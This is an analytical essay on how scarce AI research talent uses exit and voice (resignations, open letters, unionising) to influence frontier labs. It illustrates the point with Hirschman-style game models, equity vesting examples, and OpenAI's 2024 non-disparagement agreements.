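# Exit, voice and the leverage of scarce AI research talent

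## Exit, voice and the researchers who build frontier AI

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They depend on a fairly small number of researchers who know how to plan and run that training, and they compete hard to hire them. Being hard to replace may give these researchers some influence over what the labs do, and some have tried to use it. They have signed letters, resigned, founded rival companies and objected to military contracts, with varying success.

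The usual vocabulary for such questions comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, about how people respond when a firm, public service or state gets worse. Scholars have cited it more than 30,000 times, according to *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Schoppa's look back at the book after fifty years.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

Exit means leaving an organisation out of dissatisfaction with it. Voice means trying to change the organisation by objecting, from inside or outside. *Exit and voice*, a dictionary entry by Hirschman (2008), defines exit as withdrawal from an unsatisfactory relationship and voice as the attempt to improve it through communication.

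When the teaching at a local school gets worse, some parents move their children to a private school without telling the head teacher why. Others go to meetings, write to the school board and recruit more parents to do the same. Some parents who could afford the private school stay and argue for longer because they feel attached to the local one. Hirschman called this attachment loyalty, and it delays exit and makes voice more likely.

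Loyalty is the weakest of Hirschman's terms. The political philosopher Brian Barry called it an "ad hoc equation-filler", meaning that Hirschman could invoke it to explain almost any outcome after the event. This matters for AI labs because a researcher who stays may be attached to the company or may just stand to lose a great deal of money by leaving. In a follow-up article also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1974) conceded that he had overlooked how expensive leaving can be even for someone who feels no loyalty. His example was a manufacturer that has spent time and money teaching a supplier to make a specialised part and would have to start again with a new supplier. A researcher who has spent years learning one lab's code and methods is in a somewhat similar position.

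### How exit weakens voice and also strengthens it

The central tension in the book is between exit and voice. When exit is easy, members are less willing to use voice, and those who leave may be the ones who would have complained most. Schoppa notes that school officials might even welcome the quiet after the complaining parents have gone. Hirschman thought of the relation as hydraulic, with exit releasing pressure that would otherwise drive voice.

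He found some support in J. S. MacDonald's study of rural Italy in the ten years before the First World War. Provinces that few people left had high socialist votes and militant labourers, while provinces with heavy emigration had little of either. The pattern fits the theory but does not prove it, because MacDonald traced the difference to land tenure and the organisation of farming, which could have shaped both emigration and militancy.

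But the possibility of exit also makes voice more effective, because a firm has a reason to listen to someone it might lose. A threat of exit is a demand backed by a stated or understood readiness to leave. It is credible only if the researcher would rather leave than stay on the firm's terms.

The political scientists William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder built a formal model of this in 2017, with a government and a citizen as the two players. Schoppa sets out its conditions, which carry over to a lab and a researcher without much strain. Let *L* be what the lab loses if the researcher goes, and *C* what it would cost the lab to concede. Let *E* be the researcher's cost of leaving, and *B* the value to the researcher of the concession. The lab gives way only when

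*L* > *C* and *E* < *B*.

The first condition is about how much the firm depends on the researcher, and the second is about whether the threat to leave is credible. Together they give the researcher leverage, the ability to make a firm do something it otherwise wouldn't by being able to withhold something it needs. The same person can have leverage over some matters and none over others. A lab might readily give a valued researcher more computing power for experiments, because *C* is small. But delaying a major product could cost the lab far more than losing any one researcher, and then even an excellent outside offer would give the researcher no leverage over the decision.

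In the model, such power can work without anyone speaking. Clark and his co-authors give the example of the Wallenbergs, a family that controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market. Social Democratic governments kept taxes on invested capital low without the family needing to object, because they knew it could take its money abroad.

Clark and his co-authors concluded from the model that voice has power only where exit is possible. Schoppa disagrees because the model starts with a group that has already organised itself, and Schoppa thinks organising is most of politics. People who cannot leave have the strongest reason to organise. Schoppa therefore expects leaders to respond when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but less so in between, when the most restless members leave and the rest are too few or too comfortable to organise. Hirschman had made a related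 point about American parties. Activists far from the political centre had no other party to join, yet they helped Barry Goldwater in 1964 and George McGovern in 1972 win their parties' presidential nominations.

According to the 1974 article, the subject of a complaint affects how people respond. Customers stop buying a firm's food when it loses its taste, but they protest when it is a health hazard. When people think the public interest is at stake, some of them find objecting rewarding in itself, so voice is less of a burden. By that reasoning, a researcher worried about a model's safety may speak up even with three job offers.

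The other concerns what a firm learns from exit. If dissatisfied customers keep switching among equally bad suppliers, each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them, and none learns that anything is wrong. The same could happen when researchers move among a handful of labs with similar practices.

### Leaving and objecting are separate choices

Barry (1974), in *Review Article*, a long critique of the internal logic of Hirschman's book, argued that an unhappy member makes two decisions, whether to leave and whether to object, and can combine them in any way. This corrected the book's impression that the member picks either exit or voice. Hirschman's later dictionary entry also treats the two as compatible.

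| | Objects | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves** | Exit with protest: Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to products | Silent exit: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left the same week with public praise for the company |
| **Stays** | Staying and objecting: about 200 Google DeepMind employees signed a letter in 2024 against military contracts | Staying silent: an engineer dislikes a contract but waits for the next block of shares |

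The combination in the top left is usually called resignation in protest. The last example is invented because people who stay and keep quiet leave no record. Counts of open letters and angry resignations will therefore miss some of the discontent inside a company, and nobody knows how much.

The boxes also don't distinguish between two kinds of "staying and objecting". A petition may only ask the company to reconsider, but the letter of November 2023 combined voice with a threat of exit, as most of OpenAI's staff said they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned.

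### The workforce

Most researchers who build frontier AI work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, or for smaller companies started by those firms' former employees. China also has strong labs, but the best-documented disputes between researchers and management have happened in the United States and Britain.

Only some employees of a frontier lab are hard to replace. Anthropic had roughly 5,300 employees when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). They include salespeople, lawyers, recruiters and product engineers, for whom there is a large labour market.

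The elite researchers are a much smaller group, and estimates of its size depend on who counts as elite. Their scarce skill is largely judgement about large, expensive experiments. Training a frontier model ties up thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, so a lab cannot try every idea at full size. Researchers have to decide which results from small models will hold for a big one, what mixture of data to use, and what to do when a run starts to go wrong. Labs publish little of this, and researchers learn it mainly by taking part in training runs, which only a few companies can afford.

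In the model above, *L* is large for a single elite researcher. For the wider staff, it becomes large only when many act together, because a lab can replace most of them one at a time but could not replace half of them in a week.

Safety researchers, who study how to keep AI systems under control and test them for dangerous abilities, fit neither description neatly. Many are as skilled as the people who design the training runs and could easily find work elsewhere. But a company may not need them to ship its next model. That depends partly on whether managers, customers or regulators insist on safety work.

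### Salary, shares and tender offers

A lab pays its researchers a salary, often a bonus, and shares or rights to shares. For senior people, the shares are usually the largest part. The company promises a number of shares at the start, and these vest, meaning the employee comes to own them, over several years. Employees normally lose unvested shares when they leave.

A researcher who receives a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years would own $1.5 million of it after eighteen months and forfeit the other $2.5 million by resigning. If the share price had tripled by then, the forfeited part would be worth $7.5 million. Many companies also set a "cliff", an initial period, traditionally a year, during which nothing vests. Because firms tend to make new grants before the old ones run out, a researcher may always have unvested equity to lose by leaving.

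Even vested shares can be hard to sell before a company lists on a stock exchange, because employees have no open market for them and often need the company's permission to sell privately. Most employees get cash through a tender offer, in which investors buy their shares at a fixed price during a set period. The company generally decides who may take part and how much each person may sell.

OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025. They had to have held the shares for two years, and each could sell at most $30 million worth, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 36氪. In August 2026 OpenAI arranged another sale, of about $7 billion. This time the company itself bought the shares, from both current and former employees, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), also in Chinese.

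It is hard to say in general whether cash from share sales weakens or strengthens an employee's ties to the company. 36氪 observes that founders have traditionally resisted large sales before a listing for fear that newly rich staff would work less hard. In the same article, it interprets OpenAI's sales as a defence against poaching by Meta and others, because people who have already sold some shares are more willing to wait for the rest of their money. Employees do not always want to sell. Anthropic's staff sale earlier in 2026 was smaller than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly been willing to spend, and 金融界 suggests that some employees expected a better price after the company went public.

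Anthropic went public in November, pricing its shares at $83 on the 18th to trade on Nasdaq from the next day (Anthropic, 2026). The offering closed on the 20th with 1.127 billion shares sold, only about 24 million of them by existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Most staff still have to wait to sell, because companies that go public usually bar insiders from selling for some months, a restriction called a lock-up. A filing of 10 November listed staged dates on which more restricted stock might become eligible for resale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026).

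After those dates an Anthropic researcher will be able to sell vested shares on any trading day, without the company having to arrange a sale. Unvested shares will still be a reason to stay. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* appeared on the day trading began, and early December is too soon to answer that question.

### Non-compete clauses in California

A non-compete clause in an employment contract bars the employee from joining or starting a competitor for some time after leaving. Courts in much of the world enforce such clauses if they are reasonable, but California courts do not. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, a rule that dates from 1872. In *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008), the state's Supreme Court refused to make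 an exception for narrowly drawn clauses. Since January 2024, California law has also treated these clauses as unenforceable wherever the employee signed them, and employees can sue a company that tries to enforce one.

OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a researcher there can resign on Friday and start at a competitor on Monday, but may not take code, documents or other trade secrets. A founder who sold a start-up to a larger lab may also be bound by a promise not to compete with that business, because the law allows a buyer to enforce such a promise against the seller.

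The rule is local. The US Federal Trade Commission issued a nationwide ban on most non-competes in 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside before it took effect, and the agency later dropped its appeal. Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete that goes no further than necessary to protect a legitimate business interest.

For a researcher in California, the main cost of leaving is usually money. A rival that wants someone badly enough can cover that cost by offering new shares to replace the forfeited ones. It is much less likely to do so for an employee it could find elsewhere, so the same vesting schedule can give most staff a strong reason to stay while barely deterring the most sought-after researchers from leaving.

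People disagree about the effects of this scarcity. Some argue that it gives researchers power, because a lab that cannot replace them has to take their objections seriously. Others argue that it ties researchers to their employers, because the shares and status it brings give them a stake in the company's success. A third group argues that the outcome depends on how researchers use their position, but its members disagree about whether a worried researcher does more good by staying or by resigning in protest.

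## The case that scarcity gives researchers power over their firms

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, advised AI researchers who disagreed with a company to "vote with their feet". He said there were too few researchers to meet demand, so individually they had "a lot of power". Belfield (2020) opened *Activism by the AI Community*, an early academic version of the argument, with that remark. Belfield examined six years of open letters, boycotts and walkouts, and attributed their successes to AI researchers' shared culture and to the high demand for a limited supply of researchers.

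Belfield, borrowing from research on unions, defined bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree while avoiding or absorbing one's own. Labs are vulnerable because researchers are hard to replace and a skeleton crew can't keep the work going. Belfield also described employees as "veto players", people whose agreement is necessary before anything can change. About 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew it. Before the letter, the American government and the managers of technology companies seem to have thought they could settle questions of military AI between themselves. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) takes up Belfield's explanation and treats AI workers as a force in international politics.

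### The argument for staff power

In early 2025, a venture capitalist who had invested in AI for more than a decade made a fuller case in *Researchers United?*, a Brookings essay. The essay urged people who care about the future of AI to pay less attention to chief executives and more to the staff who build the systems.

The argument starts with supply and demand. Thousands of people could do most jobs at an ordinary technology company, but an "accomplished AI technologist" told the venture capitalist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. That figure is one person's guess, and according to the essay the number has grown since. The work is closer to science than to ordinary programming, and a doctorate takes years, so a lab that loses its best people can't quickly replace them at any price.

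Staff also tend to care about different things from their leaders, according to the essay. They hear more criticism, have less pride at stake in changing their minds, and have less reason to maximise the share price above all else. Because they work directly on the models, they know which fixes would help and can make them faster than a legislature can pass a law. The venture capitalist concluded that they are "both society's first line of defense and its last". Much of their influence involves no threats, as when they affect how a company tests a model, which features it prioritises and whom it hires.

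The essay acknowledges that perhaps no employee could stop a release alone, because executives control the budgets and others, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign in frustration. The venture capitalist therefore wanted staff to organise, and suggested a staff representative on the board or a works council, a formal body through which employees advise management. The evidence is weaker than the argument, because much of it comes from private conversations with researchers and executives at the labs, and researchers are not neutral judges of their own importance.

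The writer Garrison Lovely reached a similar view from a more hostile starting point in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, published in May 2026 after British staff at Google DeepMind voted to unionise. Lovely argues that AI companies have made many voluntary promises and usually dropped them once they became expensive. When DeepMind's founders sold it to Google in 2014, they turned down twice as much money from Facebook, partly because Google promised an independent ethics board, which met once. Promises need a means of enforcement, and Lovely tells researchers that "in the absence of legislation, your labor power is one of the key levers". Lovely expects this power to weaken if AI learns to do their work.

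Staff have a lot of influence over whether a company signs a Pentagon contract, but even now Lovely doesn't expect them to turn a lab away from its main aim of building AI that can replace human workers.

By the autumn of 2026, some people outside the labs were describing staff power as a fact and complaining about it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios, reported that any deal the companies strike with the Trump administration, with each other or internationally will also have to "pass muster" with their top scientists. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers. A source close to the administration said researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates. These remarks are some evidence of researchers' power because neither speaker was a researcher claiming credit,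 although a source annoyed with a company may exaggerate the researchers' role.

Some OpenAI staff say they helped bring about the company's shift towards accepting regulation in 2026. But Curi also reports that executives were adapting to a public backlash and to safety incidents, so the shift may have had several causes. OpenAI had just fired three employees over what it called mishandling of sensitive information, and Curi reads the firings as a sign of how much dissent the company will tolerate.

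### A model with one lab and one researcher

All these arguments depend heavily on how much a lab needs its researchers. Leverage also requires a credible threat to leave. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) derives both conditions from a game that shows why neither is enough alone.

Suppose the lab adopts a policy that the researcher dislikes. The lab gains 1 from the policy, and the researcher would gain 1 if the lab reversed it. Keeping the researcher is worth *L* to the lab. The researcher gets 0 from staying and accepting the policy, and *E* from leaving. *E* is now a payoff instead of a cost, so a higher *E* means a better alternative elsewhere. Objecting reduces the researcher's payoff by *c*, which covers the effort and any trouble with managers. Both sides know all these values.

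The researcher moves first and can leave, accept the policy or object. If the researcher objects, the lab either gives way or ignores the objection. If the lab ignores it, the researcher then decides whether to leave.

| What happens | Researcher gets | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher leaves at once | *E* | 1 |
| Researcher stays and accepts the policy | 0 | 1 + *L* |
| Researcher objects and the lab gives way | 1 − *c* | *L* |
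| Researcher objects, the lab ignores it, researcher leaves | *E* − *c* | 1 |
| Researcher objects, the lab ignores it, researcher stays | −*c* | 1 + *L* |

We solve such a game by starting at the end. A researcher whom the lab has ignored gets *E* − *c* by leaving and −*c* by staying. Objecting subtracts *c* in both cases, so the researcher leaves only if *E* is greater than 0.

The lab can work out in advance what the researcher will do. If *E* is zero or less, the researcher will stay whatever happens. The lab then gets 1 + *L* by ignoring the objection and only *L* by giving way, so it ignores the objection, however valuable the researcher is. If *E* is positive, the researcher will leave if the lab ignores the objection. The lab must then choose between the policy, worth 1, and the researcher, worth *L*, so it gives way only if *L* is greater than 1.

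The researcher can work that out too. If both conditions hold, objecting yields 1 − *c*, while leaving at once yields *E*. The researcher therefore objects if *E* is no greater than 1 − *c*, and otherwise simply goes. So voice works only when

*L* > 1 and 0 < *E* ≤ 1 − *c*.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a lab wants to close a researcher's safety project and give its chips to a product team. The chips are worth $10 million to the lab, and keeping the researcher is worth $30 million. If the value of the chips is set to 1, the value of keeping the researcher, *L*, is 3.

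The researcher would give up $2 million in pay to save the project, so a payoff of 1 on the researcher's scale represents $2 million. The two sides can use different scales because neither compares its payoff with the other's. A rival has offered the researcher a job worth $1 million more than staying without the project, after accounting for the loss of unvested shares, so *E* is 0.5. Objecting would be as bad for the researcher as losing $200,000, so *c* is 0.1.

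If the lab ignores an objection, the researcher will leave, because leaving then yields 0.4 and staying yields −0.1. The lab would have the chips but no researcher, a payoff of 1, whereas giving way yields 3, so it gives way. The researcher foresees this and objects, and the project survives. Objecting yields the researcher 0.9, compared with 0.5 for leaving without objecting and 0 for keeping quiet.

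Now suppose that the lab's share price has risen and the researcher would forfeit much more by resigning. The rival's offer is now worth $400,000 less than staying without the project, so *E* is −0.2. A threat to resign would no longer be believable, so the lab would ignore an objection and keep both the chips and the researcher, for a payoff of 4. The researcher sees that objecting would be wasted effort and says nothing. The researcher has lost their leverage even though the lab still values them at $30 million.

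If *E* is 0.5 again but the lab has hired several people with the same skills, losing this researcher would cost only $6 million, so *L* is 0.6. The threat to leave is credible, but the lab would rather have the chips than keep the researcher. So the researcher takes the other job without objecting.

A very good outside offer can also lead a researcher to leave without using voice. If *L* is 3 again but the rival's job is worth $1.9 million more than staying without the project, *E* is 0.95. The lab would have given way, but the researcher does better by leaving at once than by arguing first. To an outsider, this resignation looks the same as the previous one, in which the lab would not have given way.

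Labs can change *E*. By 2017 DeepMind's founders were worried about what Google would do with their inventions, and they tried to break away. Google raised salaries and stock awards for them and their staff, and they stayed, as Lovely recounts from *New York Times* reporting. The model leaves out the option of raising pay, since a lab in it can only give way or refuse. But Curi mentions favourable vesting schedules among the perks of elite researchers, and faster vesting would raise *E*.

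Researchers may also withhold their value without resigning. Clark and colleagues count reduced effort as a kind of exit. Some of the union's supporters at Google DeepMind have considered "research strikes", in which staff would continue making minor updates but hold back anything likely to substantially improve Gemini, Google's main AI product. The company would lose part of *L* while the strikers kept their shares, at least until a manager noticed.

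### Power without protest

In the game so far, the researcher responds to a policy the lab has already adopted. Clark and colleagues then added an earlier step in which the lab chooses whether to adopt the policy. If the lab depends on the researcher and knows the researcher could leave, it doesn't adopt the policy, because it would later have to either reverse the decision after an argument or lose someone worth more than the policy.

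Nobody objects in this longer game, because people with leverage, like the Wallenbergs, don't need to and people without it would be wasting their time. If an executive decides against a military bid because of how three senior researchers might react, there is no petition for a journalist to find. Counts of letters and walkouts will therefore tend to understate both researchers' power and their discontent.

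Silence among staff fits this conclusion, but it fits the opposite view equally well, since staff who can't easily leave would also keep quiet. Anyone who already believes in staff power could therefore mistake silence for confirmation. Clark and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell the two cases apart. For decades most observers thought that the East German government could do without its citizens' support, because few of them protested. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which suddenly gave East Germans a way out. Many took to the streets, and the government gave way. It had depended on its citizens all along, but had been able to ignore them because they couldn't leave. A comparable test for a lab would be a sudden change in its researchers' outside options. The closest so far is probably OpenAI in November 2023, when the staff could go to Microsoft.

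People do protest in practice, and the model can explain this if researchers and labs are unsure about each other. A researcher may object in the belief that the lab needs them, and find out that it doesn't. Uncertainty can also help the researcher. A lab that can't tell who would resign may make concessions to people who would have stayed anyway, so a researcher with no other offers has good reason not to say so. But researchers who are unsure how much the lab needs them may leave without asking for anything, and the lab then loses people it would have listened to.

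### One researcher and a whole team

Clark and colleagues define dependence as a relation between a government and a particular citizen or group of citizens. Applied to a lab, this means that the lab can depend on its training team as a whole but hardly at all on any one member.

If the dispute with the researcher worth $30 million were instead about a product launch worth $500 million to the lab, *L* would fall to 0.06, and the lab would readily let the researcher go. If twenty such researchers threatened to leave together, the lab would stand to lose $600 million, and *L* for the group would be 1.2. The true figure is probably higher, because colleagues can cover for one missing person but not for twenty. However, all twenty need somewhere acceptable to go, and each has to believe that the others will leave too, because someone who resigns alone gives up a job without stopping the launch.

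This helps to reconcile Hassabis's remark about individual power with the admission in the Brookings essay that perhaps no employee could stop a release, since the two concern decisions of different sizes. A few people may have individual leverage over quite large decisions. Curi reports that hiring contests in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and a lab that pays that much for one person presumably expects to lose at least as much without them.

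*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) deals with the collective case. Voice means organising to bargain with the leadership, which reduces the staff's payoff by *w*. The two sides divide a total value of 1. If all the staff leave, they get *s* and the firm gets *f*. These add up to less than 1, so an agreement could leave both sides better off.

Staff who don't organise get a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm gives them *s*, exactly enough to stop them leaving. Staff who do organise can demand half of the gain from avoiding a walkout, which brings their share to (1 + *s* − *f*)/2. Organising is worthwhile if the difference between the two shares is greater than its cost, or

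*w* < (1 − *s* − *f*)/2.

In an invented example, *s* is 0.3, *f* is 0.1 and *w* is 0.2. Staff get 0.3 if they don't organise and 0.6 if they do, or 0.4 after the cost of organising, so they organise. Then rival labs improve their offers and *s* rises to 0.7. The firm now has to give unorganised staff 0.7. Organised staff would get 0.8, but only 0.6 after the cost, so staff stop organising, even as their payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.7.

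The same formula yields both of Hirschman's claims about exit, that good alternatives strengthen people who have already organised and that they weaken the reason to organise. If that holds at AI labs, a hiring boom might improve how companies treat their researchers while making a union less likely.

A low *f*, meaning the firm would do badly without its staff, makes organising more attractive. Gehlbach's example of the reverse is Russia in the 1990s, where workers often put up with long wage delays without striking. The delays were concentrated at employers that dominated the local labour market and had little to fear from people leaving. Gehlbach also found that leaders always gain by making it harder to organise but don't always gain by making it harder to leave, because people who can't leave have more reason to organise.

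### What the models assume

As Schoppa points out, neither model explains how people come to act together. Gehlbach assumes that members coordinate whenever they would be better off organised. Clark and colleagues set the problem aside and say that solving it may be necessary for influence but is far from sufficient. The omission matters greatly at a lab, because if twenty researchers force a delay, hundreds of colleagues who risked nothing also benefit, so everyone has a reason to let someone else sign first.

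Gehlbach also assumes that all members are alike, but acknowledges that real organisations can exploit the differences between them. East Germany encouraged some of its loudest opponents to emigrate while keeping everyone else in. A lab might likewise be relieved to see its most persistent critic join a competitor, even if it would try hard to keep the rest of that person's team.

In Clark and colleagues' model of the game between lab and researcher, public embarrassment has almost no role. They accept that an objection may hurt the firm, but assume the damage is the same whether or not the firm gives way, so it can't affect the firm's decision. In practice, a company can often end a bad news story by conceding. Belfield thought Google was more vulnerable to bad publicity than Palantir, a software contractor with a few large clients, because Google needs the public to keep using its services.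 Researchers who would never resign may therefore have some leverage that the model leaves out.

Both models also assume that the researcher and the lab want different things, and describe only which one prevails. If researchers agree with their managers about what to build and how fast, their scarcity doesn't change those decisions. They may also use their leverage to get higher pay, more chips or an earlier release. Clark and colleagues point out that it isn't inherently good for a government to give way to people who can leave, since those people may be pursuing a special interest.

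The claim that powerful researchers will make AI safer thus needs separate evidence about what researchers want. The Brookings essay mostly asserts that they care more than their bosses do. Belfield cites a small survey of British technology workers in which 16 per cent of those in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers overall. That suggests AI workers were unusually principled, or at least found it easier to act on their principles. But the survey dates from 2019, before frontier labs began to offer some researchers hundreds of millions of dollars, and people who expect to become rich if a lab succeeds may want much the same things as its managers.

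## The case that scarcity ties researchers to company interests

A company that can't easily replace a researcher can try to keep them by paying them in its own shares, so that they profit if the company does. On this view, scarcity works in the employer's favour, because the researchers with the most leverage receive the largest stakes. By the time their threat to resign would worry the company, they stand to lose a lot of money by leaving.

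Lovely, who mostly argues that AI staff have power, accepts that large technology companies have held off unions with generous pay and benefits, a method older than the AI industry. But the value of AI companies has risen unusually fast. OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion to $852 billion in less than a year, according to 36氪.

Researchers who resign lose any shares they have yet to earn, which makes leaving expensive. The shares they already own may change what they want the company to do. Labs may also attract and hire people who agreed with them before receiving any shares. These effects are easy to confuse, but they have different remedies. For instance, a rival can replace the shares a researcher loses by resigning, but that gives the researcher a stake in the rival and doesn't change their beliefs.

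### What a researcher loses by leaving in the second year

Suppose a researcher joins a lab with a grant of 48,000 shares, worth $100 each, which vest evenly over four years. After twenty months, the researcher owns 20,000 shares and the other 28,000 have not vested. If the share price has risen to $250 by then, resigning means forfeiting unvested shares worth $7 million.

That $7 million overstates the cost of leaving, because it is pay for the next 28 months of work, and another employer would also pay for those months. If a rival offers the same salary and $1.5 million a year in shares, the researcher would receive $3.5 million in shares over that time, so leaving would cost the remaining $3.5 million.

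If the share price had stayed at $100, the unvested shares would be worth only $2.8 million, and the researcher would gain $700,000 by taking the rival's offer. The price rise ties the researcher to the lab, because the researcher now earns $3 million a year in shares for work that other labs would pay half as much for. The tie weakens as the shares vest. After forty months, leaving would cost the researcher only $1 million, unless the lab had made a new grant.

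In the game between a lab and a researcher, the value of leaving, *E*, would be negative at twenty months, so the lab could safely ignore an objection. A rival that badly wanted this researcher could make the threat to leave credible again by offering the full $7 million.

Competition has shortened the cliff, the wait before a new employee's first shares vest. OpenAI cut it from twelve months to six in April 2025, and xAI made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). OpenAI dropped the wait in December 2025. Anthropic still had a six-month wait in September 2026.

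For the researcher in the example, the three rules would work out as follows, assuming that shares vest monthly once any wait is over.

| Leaves after | Shares kept with a one-year wait | With a six-month wait | With no wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 8 months | 0 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| 20 months | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The change only helps people who leave in their first year. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before receiving any shares. The change should also make it safer for new employees to object. But it doesn't affect the $3.5 million that gives the researcher a reason to stay at twenty months.

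Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested shares when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI. He had worked there for four months, and his first shares would have vested two months later. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He was clearly willing to lose money, but he'd had little time to build up a stake in Anthropic, and he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and had presumably kept their vested stock.

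### Owned shares and the wish for a higher price

Vested shares may affect a researcher's judgement, though they don't normally stop anyone from leaving, because people keep them when they go. At $250 a share, the whole grant in the example is worth $12 million. Suppose the researcher thinks a model needs three more months of testing, and that a delay would lower the share price by 10 per cent. Persuading the company to delay would cost the researcher $1.2 million, while a colleague without shares would lose nothing. After resigning, the researcher would still own 20,000 shares and would lose $500,000 if public criticism lowered the price by the same percentage.

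Few people would make this calculation openly, so its influence is hard to prove. Elon Musk's lawyers tried to prove it in a lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company. According to a 2026 report in The American Bazaar, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, agreed in testimony that his stake was worth close to $30 billion, and the lawyers said that financial incentives had led him to support Sam Altman, the chief executive behind the conversion. But Musk's lawyers had every reason to argue this, and Brockman, as a co-founder, might have supported the plan anyway.

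Some people do publicly question the value of their own shares. Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of stock that he couldn't sell until some time after the company went public. Within a day he publicly advised former colleagues to sell whatever they could, because he thought the frontier labs were overvalued and OpenAI's price could fall by half. In *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026), he said the shares were a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about them. He suspected that most of his former colleagues avoided thinking about such questions. But his criticism was mainly about the labs' finances, and his new company planned to sell training data to those same labs, so he still depended on the industry.

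Owning shares ties staff to a company less once they can sell them. OpenAI staff sold $1.5 billion of stock in 2024, according to 金融界, before the much larger sales of October 2025 and August 2026. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). In the October 2025 sale, 36氪 reports, about 75 people reached the limit of $30 million each and the other 525 or so received an average of $8.3 million, which is enough for someone to afford to resign on principle or be fired for objecting.

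OpenAI staff could sell only shares they had held for two years. According to 36氪, this excluded those who had joined after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, however important their current work was. The limit on sales left some of the longest-serving staff with large holdings they couldn't sell. The next sale also gives staff a reason to wait. OpenAI's staff were expecting a tender offer when they threatened to leave in November 2023.

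A stock market listing should do more, because it eventually lets employees sell on their own schedule. Before its listing, Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. Its shares opened at $111.50 in November 2026 and closed that Friday at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An employee with 20,000 locked-up shares would have lost $464,000 on paper without being able to sell. Once the lock-ups end, staff who worry that their shares bias their judgement can sell the vested ones and put the money elsewhere. If they keep those shares, it will be harder to argue that the company has trapped them.

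### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI could also use shares that employees already owned to keep them quiet after they left. It paid staff in "units" of a holding company, which worked much like shares. OpenAI (2024) told a departing employee in a letter that anyone with vested units had to sign a release within 60 days to keep them. In the release, the employee gave up legal claims against the company and promised, with no end date, not to disparage it to any third party in ways likely to harm its reputation.

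The employee also had to keep the terms secret from everyone except immediate family and a few professional advisers, unless the law required or protected the disclosure. In return, the employee kept the units that had already vested, though OpenAI could try to recover them if the employee broke the agreement.

If these terms had applied to the researcher in the example, refusing to sign would have put the $5 million of vested shares at risk, on top of the $7 million lost by leaving. The release penalised resigning in protest without adding to the cost of leaving silently.

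Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership, refused to sign. In a discussion started by the user simeon_c on the online forum LessWrong, he estimated that the equity he was giving up had made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say and was "a bit scared of media attention". He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined.

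Kelsey Piper then made the terms public in Vox. Her article, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), reported that former employees could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. In a post reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox followed up with leaked documents that showed the company pressing people to sign as they left, according to Business Insider's *Documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured departing employees over equity* (2024).

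Current employees raised concerns too, and OpenAI gave way within a week of the first article. On 23 May it told former staff, in a commitment that covered Kokotajlo, that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the promise not to disparage the company, unless the promise was mutual, and said it would remove the language from future exit papers, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose name appears on the exit letter as general counsel, apologised.

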